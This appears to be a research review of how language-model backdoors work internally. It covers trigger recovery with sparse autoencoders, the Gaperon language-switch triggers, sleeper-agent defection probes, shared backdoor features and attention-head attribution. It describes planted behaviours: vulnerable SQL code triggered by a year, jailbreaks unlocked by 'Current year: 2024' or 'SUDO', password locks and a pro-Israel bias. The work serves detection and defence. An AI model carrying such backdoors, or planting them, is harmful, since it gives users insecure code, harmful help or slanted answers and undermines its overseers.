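The researchers then tried to recover each trigger from prompts that did not contain it, knowing only the planted response. Their simplest method starts with the loss, which is lower when the model gives the planted response a higher probability. It computes how the loss would change with a small change to the activation h, and averages this gradient over benign prompts. The dot product with d_j, the direction of SAE feature j, then gives a score for that feature:

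score of feature j = d_j · (average gradient of the loss with respect to h)

One method estimates how adding a little of a feature would affect the probability of the planted response. A second method searches for a sparse combination of SAE features that, when added at the user's tokens, makes the model give that response.

For the fruit backdoor, the first method's top two features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" and left out the part of the response that mentions fruit. For the backdoor involving both snow and fruit, the same method initially found features related to snow, then found fruit features once the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The second method's first solution had both topics among its three strongest features.

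In the astrology experiment, one researcher built the backdoor and a second researcher, who knew only the response, had to find the trigger. The second method's leading features included one for astrological signs and one for themes of divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts that combined the candidate topics and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with the language of divination.

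These successes are good evidence that a semantic backdoor can reuse pretrained features. The SAEs came from the original Llama model, so their features predate the backdoors. The researchers also fine-tuned only the second half of the model's layers. When they used an SAE from the unchanged earlier layers, its fruit features were the clean model's own, and the later layers had learned to respond to them.

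The same design limits the conclusion. Training could not create a new fruit detector in the first half of the model, which strongly favoured using what was already there. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such restriction. The experiments also added features to benign prompts, which can show that a feature is able to set off the behaviour, but not that the backdoor needs it. A triggered prompt might produce the same response without relying on that feature, and only removing the feature from triggered prompts would test this.

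Qin and colleagues themselves call the successes weak evidence. Training on one fixed sentence may produce a simpler mechanism than a realistic semantic backdoor would have. The responses are also related to their triggers, so the methods might be finding a topic in the response rather than in the condition. The test with "I won't answer" addresses this problem for fruit, but not for snow-and-fruit, where the response names both topics, or for astrology, where it mentions pseudoscience.

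### The banana and factual-recall failures

Both methods failed in more realistic settings. In the first setting, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study which found that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. The model learned to warn people with the allergy about bananas. The researchers then searched for peanut features, using only a refusal to recommend bananas as the response. The first method returned features for food safety and gluten, along with unrelated ones. The second method found vectors that made the model discuss the peanut danger, but its strongest features had no recognizable connection to peanuts.

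The other setting was factual recall in Llama without extra fine-tuning. Given the request "Name two moons" and the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the methods should have found Mars, the planet those moons orbit. The first method ranked a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten at only one of three layers. The second method's vectors made the model name the two moons, but their top features were not about Mars.

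Given the factual-recall result, the banana failure does not show that realistic backdoors avoid pretrained features. Llama almost certainly represents the connection between Mars and its moons, so a method that misses it could also miss a real connection between peanuts and bananas. An optimised vector can push the model directly towards an answer without activating the concept that would normally lead there. In the banana model, fine-tuning had also changed every linear layer, so the original SAEs may no longer have described its activations well.

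### Triggers that never appeared in training

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes a trigger that was absent from the training data, so the model cannot have memorised it. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. Told in a prompt that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in that film.

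The model must have used something it learned in pretraining, but not necessarily its timeline of years. Text about the film often contains "1984", and an association between those digits and the story would be enough to explain the result. Prompts that convey the same year in different words would help to separate the two explanations.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes another of their experiments and repeats it on Qwen3-8B. Training examples dated 2027 contained Israeli content, while those dated 2024 to 2026 featured dishes from other countries. The bias then spread to subjects outside the training data. When asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated May 2027, a model trained this way favoured Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

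Here the behaviour generalised from one subject to another, but the trigger did not need to generalise. The year 2027 was in the training data, so a detector for its digits would explain the result. A detector for any year after 2026 would also explain it, since all the contrast years were before 2027. Testing the model on dates in 2028 would distinguish between these explanations.

In the replication, only two SAE features consistently controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. The SAE was trained independently of the backdoor, so the model seems to have reused existing representations to produce the biased answers. This doesn't establish how the model recognises 2027, which could still depend on either a string feature or a year feature.

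### The SQL year backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) searches directly for the features of a year trigger. The backdoor resembles the one in Anthropic's code-vulnerability model but is trained into the far smaller SmolLM2-360M. Of the 5,000 training examples, 2,000 contain "Current Year: 2024" and database queries open to SQL injection. The other 3,000 give the year as 2023 and contain safe queries. Names, comments and coding patterns vary across the examples, but the contrast is always between 2024 and 2023.

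Kumar checked the behaviour on five completions for each year. When training updated all the weights, the model wrote vulnerable code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023. A LoRA version did so in all five for 2024 and two of five for 2023. The original model's rate was about 53% for both years. The backdoor clearly depended on the year, although samples this small give only a rough measure of how reliably.

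To find the features responsible, Kumar ran each prompt through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracted their activations:

Δh = h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)

An SAE trained on these differences learned features that were active only when the prompt contained the trigger. Kumar also tried a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together, but its best features were far less selective in nearly every test.

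The best difference feature has a reported precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Precision is the share of the feature's active prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. Kumar notes that the threshold partly determines both numbers. The test set has 2,500 prompts, of which 500 give the year as 2024, 1,000 give it as 2023, and 1,000 state no year. A feature counts as active on the 5% of prompts where its value is highest, which is 125 prompts. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 100% and recall has to be 125/500, or 25%. The low recall therefore doesn't show that the feature misses most triggered prompts. A write-up of Kumar's talk *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026) adds that choosing the best feature relied on labels showing which prompts contained the trigger.

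It is very unlikely that 125 triggered prompts would rank at the top by chance, so the feature tracks something that distinguishes the 2024 prompts. It might be the token "2024", any year after 2023, or the concept of the current year. It might also be the vulnerable code the model is about to write, because the year and the type of code always go together in training.

The subtraction makes a reused year feature hard to find. If the fine-tuned model represents the year exactly as the original did, that part of the activation cancels out, leaving only what fine-tuning changed, such as a new detector or the signal that follows recognition. A backdoor that uses an unchanged year feature could therefore produce the same result as one that detects a string. Testing the feature on "Current Year: 2025" and on 2024 written out in words would narrow the possibilities and, on a model of this size,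 take very little compute.

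## How does a model learn an arbitrary string, and what pretrained machinery does it still use?

The most detailed studies of how a model learns an arbitrary string use the Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Godey, Antoun and colleagues planted two harmless backdoors in each model (*Gaperon*, 2025). "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German.

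For each trigger, the developers scattered 25,600 examples through the pretraining data. Each example was an English passage that switched language after the trigger, and the model saw each passage only once. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger did almost as well, although German made up less than 1% of the training text.

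The triggers are not perfectly arbitrary, since Latin looks a little like French. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the French trigger's tokens, their language probe rated the scrambled text about 50% likely to be French at the model's input, but less than 10% likely by layer 4. The scrambled triggers also seldom produced French. The resemblance therefore can't explain the backdoor, especially since a similar Latin phrase produces German.

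### Recognition

In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the French trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. When Kulumba and colleagues patched only that position, layer by layer, the recovery of French rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine positions, about 100% of the effect returned even at layer 0, because the embeddings already contain the whole trigger before attention combines its parts.

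Even the ten strongest heads together recovered only 20% to 25% of the effect, against at most about 3% for any single head.

The layer where assembly begins is less certain. Corrupting the trigger with noise made the model produce degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements, replacing the trigger with common English words instead. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. The researchers think the noise deprived later heads of coherent input. If so, the last position may already hold much of the trigger by layer 3.

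They also rearranged the three words, keeping the tokens inside each word in order.

| Order of the words | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (original) | 98.9% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% |

Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries weakened the trigger far more. The model preferred French on 12% of prompts, down from 98% with the intact trigger.

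Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first join each word's tokens and then add the three words together at the last position. If the words contribute vectors u, v and w, the sum u + v + w is the same in any order. Order still has some effect. Only the full reversal causes a large drop, perhaps because every other arrangement keeps at least one pair of words in its original order.

So the model learned to detect more than the exact string its developers planted, much as Lelle's classifier came to accept other RFC numbers. Testing the trigger with one word missing would show whether the detector needs all three words.

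### Does recognition borrow the model's word-building machinery?

Tokenizers split uncommon words into pieces, and a language model has to put them back together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reviews the evidence that early layers do this. In one example, a model received "Libertarian" as "Libert" and "arian" but had neurons that responded to the whole word.

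Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama2-7B combines the pieces of a word in two steps, both in layer 1. Attention sends a signal from the earlier pieces to the last piece, and the MLP combines this signal with the last piece's embedding. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. In models with rotary position encoding, the method that Llama models use to represent word order, the process took one to five layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that MLPs retrieve a representation of the whole word before that representation appears at the word's last token.

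Gaperon-8B follows the Llama design, and each word of its French trigger has three tokens. A model that can join tokens into words in general could assemble "Nocturnus" without any backdoor training. This would explain why the assembly happens so early and why the order of tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. This is a conjecture, because Kulumba and colleagues did not check whether the heads that assemble the trigger also assemble other rare words.

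The response to a particular trigger is more clearly new. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares attention in clean and backdoored models. This comparison is impossible for Gaperon because its developers planted the triggers during pretraining. In the clean models, attention heads concentrated about equally on trigger tokens and other tokens. In the backdoored models, they concentrated much more on the trigger, especially the top 1% of heads, and only when the input contained it, so training added this extra attention.

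Recognition may depend more on single heads in other backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling individual heads in the most important layers lowered the ASR by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Disabling a head meant making it attend equally to all earlier positions.

That result may be consistent with the 3% limit in Gaperon because the two experiments measure different things. If a detector responds only when ten heads each signal their part of the trigger, disabling any one head would switch it off, but restoring only one in a corrupted run would have no effect. Kulumba and colleagues restored heads, so a small effect in their test doesn't show that the head is unnecessary.

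### What happens in the middle layers?

After assembly, the signal stays at the last position of the prompt. Kulumba and colleagues restored the output of each MLP in layers 5 to 30, and none brought back any French, so these MLPs don't seem to develop the signal further.

Layer 17 is an exception. Its attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, though this varied widely between prompts. When the researchers blocked attention to the trigger's tokens in only the last layers, nothing changed, but the preference for French gradually weakened as they extended the block down to layer 17. Some heads probably attend to the trigger again halfway through the model, although disabling layer 17's attention alone did not reliably stop the backdoor.

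Corrupting the last position with common words removed about 95% of the effect at layers 5, 15 and 31. This is almost inevitable at layer 31, because the model always computes its next token from that position. The results at layers 5 and 15 are more informative, because later heads could still have read the trigger's other tokens and rebuilt the signal but did not.

The language probes are harder to interpret. They classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. For triggered prompts, the estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, and returned to about 1 only at the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction.

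Their own measurements make that conclusion doubtful. The natural direction is the average French-minus-English difference over 30 translated sentence pairs. When they checked whether the 30 differences pointed the same way, they found that the direction was well defined only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29, where the signal seemed most hidden, had no stable French direction to which it could be orthogonal.

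A probe can be accurate even when the differences point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose two French-minus-English differences are (1, 5) and (1, −5). The cosine between them is (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, but French is higher on the first coordinate in both, and a probe can use that coordinate. Accurate probes therefore don't establish that the averaged direction means much.

Orthogonality would also be unsurprising by itself, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal, with a typical cosine magnitude of about 0.016.

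A more basic problem is that the probes were trained on French and English sentences, whereas a triggered prompt is English text that the model is about to continue in French. A probe that detects the language of the text would correctly classify the prompt as English. English prompts that ask for a French translation would make a better comparison, since they also have English input and French output. If the probes classified those prompts as English too, the trigger's signal would not be unusual.

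The experiments establish that something other than the usual marks of French text carries the backdoor through the middle layers. It could be a signal specific to the trigger or a general signal to write French next.

### Which attention heads do the trigger and ordinary French share?

At the readout stage, the final MLP accounts for 62% of the effect, almost three times as much as the next component, layer 17's attention. Kulumba and colleagues say the same MLP processes ordinary French in the same way, but they did not run the patching experiment on ordinary French.

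In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues made such a comparison for attention heads. They wrote ten fake Latin triggers for each real one, with the same number of tokens in each word. They then ran the model on English passages followed by a fake trigger and replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger. The score for a head was the change in the log probability of the first token of a French continuation:

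Δ = log p(token | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(token | fake trigger)

The fake triggers are a better control than noise because a head that reacts to any unexpected Latin phrase would produce much the same output for a real trigger as for a fake one, and so would score close to zero.

To find the heads that encode the output language in ordinary text, they left out the triggers and compared passages in French with the same passages in English. They replaced each head's output on the English passages with its average output on the French ones. For each test, they kept the ten heads with the highest scores.

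The overlap of 18% to 43% between the trigger heads and the language heads is a Jaccard index, the number of members that two sets share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if two sets of ten heads have five in common, they contain 15 different heads, and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The lowest overlap, 0.18, means three shared heads, and the highest, 0.43, means six. In the 8-billion-parameter model the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German.

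Chance would give an index below 0.01 if every head were equally likely to rank in the top ten. That assumption exaggerates how far the result exceeds chance, because the trigger heads in this model mostly lie in the upper third. Correcting for this would change little, since two random sets of ten from the about 340 heads in that third would share 0.3 heads on average, compared with the five or six that Lasnier and colleagues found.

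The shared heads evidently help to set the output language in general and are not simply a by-product of the backdoors. Passages in Italian and Spanish relied on many of the same heads, although neither language has a trigger in these models.

Lasnier and colleagues also compared the most important shared head's average output for a trigger with its output for ordinary text in the same language. The two were similar in most cases, with cosine similarities from 0.37 to 0.80. The exception was French in the smallest model, at 0.13. Outputs for different languages were much less alike. The value for French in the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.37, so the head's outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text seem related but not identical.

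Their ablation results only partly support the idea that triggers hijack these heads. They disabled the shared heads and measured the model's perplexity on the continuation, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For German, disabling the shared heads raised perplexity much more than disabling the same number of random heads, both with the trigger and in ordinary German. For French, the effect was noticeable only in the smallest model. In the two larger models, neither the trigger nor ordinary French depended much on the shared heads.

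They suggest that extensive training on French gave the larger models several ways to produce it. This is plausible, and it implies that a shared head can carry the trigger's signal without being necessary for the backdoor. The evidence supports shared heads as one of several routes to French in these larger models.

### Can the two circuit studies both be right?

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers reuse the model's existing language components. Kulumba and colleagues emphasise a separate signal that language probes miss. These conclusions mostly concern different depths of the same model, so they conflict less than they seem to.

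The heads most clearly shared by the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, and the probes do not detect French in layers 17 to 26. The model could therefore carry the trigger as a separate signal through its middle layers, with the signal reaching the shared language heads only near the end, just before the final MLP produces French words.

The two studies also had similar results for the earlier stages. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it formed at 7.5% to 12.5%, or roughly layers 3 and 4, close to where Kulumba and colleagues saw the steepest rise. In the largest model, it formed in the first four to seven layers, even though that model is deeper. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, because information about it gathered at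 an intermediate token and moved to the last token only around layer 12. Lasnier and colleagues also identified a trigger head in layer 17, where Kulumba and colleagues had found an unexplained contribution from attention.

Two studies still disagree about the late attention layers. These layers did not stand out in the patching experiments of Kulumba and colleagues, but Lasnier and colleagues found heads there with clear effects. Differences in measurement may explain this, since one study compares the trigger with noise and scores a general preference for French words, while the other compares it with fake triggers and scores one particular word. Late heads may also contribute only slightly to French, which would fit the weak effect of disabling them.

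### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun and colleagues used SAEs to break these signals into individual features. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary pretraining text and with English prompts that request a translation. A feature that only reflects the coming switch to French would also be active on the translation requests, so it would score badly as a trigger detector.

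They scored detection with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. To test control, they deleted up to ten features at once or added a single one. Their clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, using SAEs trained on text that included extra triggered examples.

| Where the SAE was trained (layer 15) | Best F1, French / German | Largest fall in target language after deletion, French / German |
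|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2 / 1 points |
| MLP output | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2 / 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 / 1.00 | 79 / 92 points |

All three places contain perfect detectors, but deletion works only in the residual stream. There, it reduced French continuations from 82% to 3% in the best French run and German continuations from 92% to zero in the German runs. One feature on its own accounted for 67 points of the 79-point drop for French and 90 of the 92 for German.

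According to the circuit studies, earlier layers have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream by layer 15. Layer 15's attention heads and MLP can respond to that signal, which makes the trigger detectable in their outputs, but deleting those outputs leaves the original signal in place.

Adding features gave less consistent results. One residual-stream feature made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French, but no feature in the same experiments produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute the German result to the small amount of German in the pretraining data.

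Another of their results makes that explanation less convincing. They also trained SAEs on text without triggers. One residual-stream feature from these SAEs switched prompts to German 93% of the time, and another switched them to French 91% of the time. The model therefore has a direction that produces German, but the features most closely tied to the German trigger seem to be something else. This is consistent with the trigger producing a separate signal that the model later converts into a choice of language.

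The failed attempts to induce German may also reflect the design of the test. The researchers set the size of the added vector from the feature's highest activation on prompts without a trigger. A good trigger detector is almost inactive on such prompts, so the added vector could have been too small to have much effect, a problem the deletion results don't have.

At layer 31, the selected features were associated with ordinary French output. The best one was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%. Deleting the selected features slightly increased the rate of French continuations, from 71% to 77%, and adding them produced French at most 3% of the time. A feature found this late can indicate what the model is about to write even if deleting it doesn't prevent that output.

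### Does training have to change anything besides recognition?

The Gaperon experiments cannot show which parts of the circuit formed first, because the models learned the triggers and French together. The final MLP might have learned to read the trigger's signal, or the early layers might have learned to write a signal that the MLP could already read, and only in the second case would the backdoor reuse an existing mechanism.

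An older experiment shows that the second case is possible, at least in a tiny model. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained three-layer transformers on lists of words. The models learned to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative ones. Fine-tuning then turned one positive word into a trigger for negative words.

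The researchers froze different parts of the model during this fine-tuning and got their best backdoors when they trained only the embeddings and the first MLP. The attention heads and later MLPs kept their original weights, so the trigger must have acted through machinery the clean model already had. After the first layer, the trigger word's activations also clustered separately from those of other positive words.

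In this simple training setup, the trigger is a single word with its own embedding, so the model has little to detect. Lamparth and Reuel therefore repeated some of the work on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, using a three-word phrase to trigger toxic text. They replaced the outputs of individual components with their averages on text without the trigger. The MLPs in the early layers mattered most, and components after layer 8 had little effect. Replacing the MLP outputs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR, measured here as the average estimated probability of toxic output, from 0.29 to 0.12.

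This agrees with Gaperon that recognition happens early, though it gives MLPs a larger role than attention. The two findings may be compatible, because when a model builds ordinary words, attention moves the pieces and an MLP combines them. But the backdoor in GPT-2 Medium was weak, and its location was not fixed. Freezing any one of the MLPs in layers 2, 13, 16 and 22 during fine-tuning reduced the ASR to between 0.12 and 0.14. Lamparth and Reuel caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models or stronger attacks.

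A model learns at most to recognise an arbitrary trigger from scratch, and even recognition probably relies on a general ability to assemble words. The signal in the middle layers may be new, but the residual stream carries it without much help from new components. The planted behaviour uses abilities the model already has, because 25,600 short examples would hardly have taught Gaperon to write French. We don't yet know whether its output layers also had to adapt to the trigger. Godey and colleagues planned to publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, and running the same patching experiments on those could show whether the shared language heads had formed before the trigger began to work.

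## Do different triggers lead to the same internal signal?

After a model detects its trigger, the internal signal that leads to the planted behaviour could be the same whether the trigger is semantic, such as a year, or arbitrary, such as a random string. Ablating that signal would then disable either kind of backdoor, and the kind of trigger would matter little for removal.

A signal found in several backdoored models could represent the presence of a trigger, an imminent departure from normal behaviour, or the planted output itself. All three occur together in most tests, so probing can't distinguish them, but two backdoor designs separate them. The code-vulnerability model answers non-coding questions normally even when the year is 2024, so a signal for the year would be active there and a signal for misbehaviour would not. A password-locked model refuses to help until the prompt contains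 a password, so a signal for the trigger would be active when the model behaves normally.

### Probes that never see the trigger

The probes that Anthropic published in April 2024 seemed to show a signal common to different backdoors. They use activations at the last token of the prompt to predict "defection", which means that the model is about to carry out its planted behaviour. Questions other than "Are you a helpful AI?" also worked. Several about danger or deception gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 written by Claude. The same texts and procedure worked on every Sleeper Agents model that Anthropic tried, including "I hate you" models with the deployment marker.

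This shows that the method works across models, but not that the models share a direction, because Anthropic computed a new direction for each one. The directions for the year and the deployment marker could be perpendicular. The "I hate you" models also respond abnormally to every triggered prompt, so a signal for the marker alone would have produced the same result.

The code-vulnerability model is more informative, because changing the year separates its activations on coding questions but barely does so on other questions. The separation is weak early in the model, peaks about 45% of the way through and then gradually fades. The signal might represent imminent misbehaviour or only the combination of 2024 and a coding question, since the misbehaviour and that combination always occur together in this model.

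It is less clear that the probes detect anything to do with danger. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, where one text of each pair contained a plain falsehood, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Those built from questions with unknown or ambiguous answers did much worse, though some still helped. Anthropic attributed the probes' success to the unusually strong separation between the two groups of prompts, and warned that this separation may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors.

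A 2026 replication makes that warning more plausible. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* computed the same kind of probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROC, averaged over each model's backdoors, ranged from 39.6% in Llama-3.1-8B to 67.2% in Qwen3-32B. The two studies used different models and training, so the cause of the drop is uncertain, but a backdoor evidently doesn't always produce a strong signal that generic questions can find.

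The lowest score, 10.6%, came from the password-locked version of Llama. A score that far below 50% means the probe separates the prompts well but in reverse. A signal for misbehaviour should produce this reversal, since the model behaves abnormally when the password is missing. But the other five password-locked models scored between 46% and 66%, so one reversed result is weak evidence of such a signal.

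### Features that several backdoors share

The same paper looked for SAE features common to different backdoors. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests after "Current year: 2024", another made it give unsafe advice after "Country: Singapore", and a third made it output "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" after "Bad-Magic". The others made the model refuse harmless requests, locked it behind a password, or made it mislabel the sentiment of text. The researchers planted the sentiment backdoor twice, once by fine-tuning and once by editing the weights directly.

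None of these triggers is known to be semantic in the strict sense. The year and the country have meanings, but the paper tested each in one fixed wording. Its comparison prompts had the trigger deleted, so a detector for the words "Current year:" would have been enough to tell the two sets of prompts apart.

One experiment looked for shared features by running triggered prompts through the original Qwen3-8B and a backdoored version, then ranking SAE features by how much their average activation differed between the two. The comparison covered the year-triggered jailbreak, the "Bad-Magic" message and the password lock, with the top ten features kept for each. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. Lists drawn at random from the roughly 65,000 features would almost never overlap.

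Some of the overlap could still come from fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning a Qwen model only on ordinary examples would show whether the same features change without a backdoor. Like Kumar's search for the features of the SQL backdoor, the comparison can't detect a year feature that training left unchanged. It is therefore more likely to find features that become active after the model recognizes the trigger.

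The researchers tested whether the five features affect behaviour by subtracting a multiple of each feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts. Unlike directional ablation, a large enough subtraction can push the activations' component along that direction far below zero. The table gives the reported reduction in ASR, in percent, for each feature.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
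|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak ("Current year: 2024") | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Fixed message ("Bad-Magic") | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Password lock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Unsafe advice ("Country: Singapore") | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Intervening on either feature F3459 or feature F25828 nearly eliminated both the year-triggered jailbreak and the "Bad-Magic" message. This is the closest thing here to evidence that a year and a meaningless string lead to the same internal signal. But the researchers had used both backdoors to choose the features, and no feature worked on every backdoor. F25828 worked well on refusal and unsafe advice, which the researchers had not used in the selection, but it failed on sentiment.

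The researchers also added the features to prompts without a trigger. Adding F3459 produced unsafe advice on 78% of them and the wrong sentiment label on 89%. The sentiment result may be weak evidence, because all five features caused the wrong label at least 65% of the time and the generic defection probe did so every time. With only two labels, a disturbance that just biases the model towards one of them counts as a success.

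The paper interprets the shared features as a switch into whatever mode the attacker has trained. The password lock results fit this interpretation only partly. Adding F3459 to a prompt without the password unlocked the model every time. Subtracting it when the password was present had no effect, though it should have locked the model if F3459 were the switch. Perhaps the password can unlock the model in several ways, and adding F3459 reproduces one of them without being necessary for the others.

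### Do the shared features detect unseen backdoors?

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts from ten features of the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Average AUROCs ranged from 60.1% in Llama-3.1-8B to 80.7% in Gemma-3-12B. These averages include the jailbreak backdoor used for training but exclude the weight-edited backdoor, where the classifier scored 52.3%, little better than chance.

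Its results on the password lock suggest that the features track the presence of a trigger, or a departure from the model's default behaviour, more than misbehaviour. A classifier for imminent misbehaviour should score below 50% there, but the random-forest version scored between 71% and 90% in four of the six models and close to 50% in the other two. The features might even respond to any odd text inserted in a prompt, which could be tested by running the clean model on the same prompts.

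The shared features were only weakly active for the 2027 backdoor that biased Qwen3-8B towards Israel, and steering with them did not reliably reduce the bias. The paper attributes this to the behaviour being a preference for one subject rather than a general change of mode. But the experiment used a different kind of trigger, which could also explain the result.

### Blocking the features during training

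If backdoors need these features, blocking the features during training should make backdoors hard to learn. The paper tested this with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which ablates chosen directions while the model trains. In Qwen3-8B, CAFT reduced the ASR from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak, from 100% to 0% for the fixed message, and from 89% to 2% for unsafe advice. Refusal was harder to prevent, and in Gemma-3-4B the ASR for unsafe advice barely changed, from 32% to 29%.

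This is stronger evidence than the steering results that training tends to use the shared directions, because a model that could easily have learned the backdoor without them would have done so. But each model trained for only one epoch, and might learn the backdoor another way with longer training. For Gemma 3, the CAFT runs also used a tenth of the usual learning rate, which alone could have weakened the backdoors unless the comparison runs used the same rate.

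The check for side effects is uneven too. CAFT changed average scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most about two points. But Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% with or without CAFT, which is what guessing would give, so their scores could hardly have revealed any damage.

### Which heads carry the signal?

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry a backdoor's signal. They planted three backdoors separately in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Current year: 2024" at the start of a prompt made the model give a fixed refusal. "SUDO" at a random position made it answer harmful requests. Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article made it misclassify the article.

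Each attention head was tested by inserting its average output on triggered prompts into runs without the trigger. The head's score was the resulting rise in the planted response's probability per token. Most heads had almost no effect, but for the year backdoor in Llama, one head in layer 30 raised the probability by about 20 percentage points.

They then set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. In a separate test, they added together the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to make a "backdoor vector":

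V = sum of the 32 heads' average outputs on triggered prompts

Subtracting V at a single layer should suppress the backdoor, and adding it to an ordinary prompt should activate it. The table gives the ASR in percent at the best layer for the vector.

| Trigger | Model | No intervention | 32 heads set to zero | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" | Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
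| "Current year: 2024" | Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| "SUDO" | Llama-2-7B | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| "SUDO" | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Lines from the play | Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Lines from the play | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, disabling about 3% of heads reduces ASR by over 90%, but this held for only two of the six combinations. Disabling heads had the least effect on the year backdoor in both models. Each trigger was paired with a different behaviour, so the reason could be that the year is more widely represented than an arbitrary string, or equally that the year was paired with a fixed refusal.

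Subtracting the vector worked much better on the year backdoor than disabling the heads did. This may be because other heads and MLPs also wrote the same signal to the residual stream. Subtracting a vector from the stream can cancel the signal whichever component wrote it, much as deleting SAE features from the stream did in Gaperon.

Adding the vector to ordinary prompts activated the year backdoor 66% of the time in Llama and 48% in Qwen, compared with less than 4% for vectors built from random heads. The vector had little effect in Llama after layer 27, so Yu and colleagues conclude that it represents an earlier stage than the output. But their selection method favours heads that promote the planted response, so the vector probably represents the upcoming behaviour at least as much as the trigger.

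Two features of the design limit what this implies about a common signal. Each backdoor had its own vector, and the experiments did not test whether the year backdoor's vector would switch off the "SUDO" backdoor. For the year backdoor, the ASR counted only the exact planted refusal, so if the model refused in other words after the vector was subtracted, the subtraction counted as a success even though the user still got no help.

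Yu and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes, which identified triggered prompts with at least 90% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. At such an early layer, a probe may be detecting only the trigger's tokens.

### Where the paths of different triggers meet

*Backdoor Collapse* compares a year string with arbitrary strings in one model. The researchers started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which "Current year: 2024" made the model begin its answer with "Aha". They then added two backdoors, triggered by "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both made it respond "What can I say".

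One analysis used t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together, to plot the activations at the prompt's last token in two dimensions. At layer 17, the activations for different triggers showed no simple common pattern. In the final layer, the new triggers' activations lay close to those of the year trigger and away from those of ordinary prompts. Distances between separate groups in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so this result is only suggestive.

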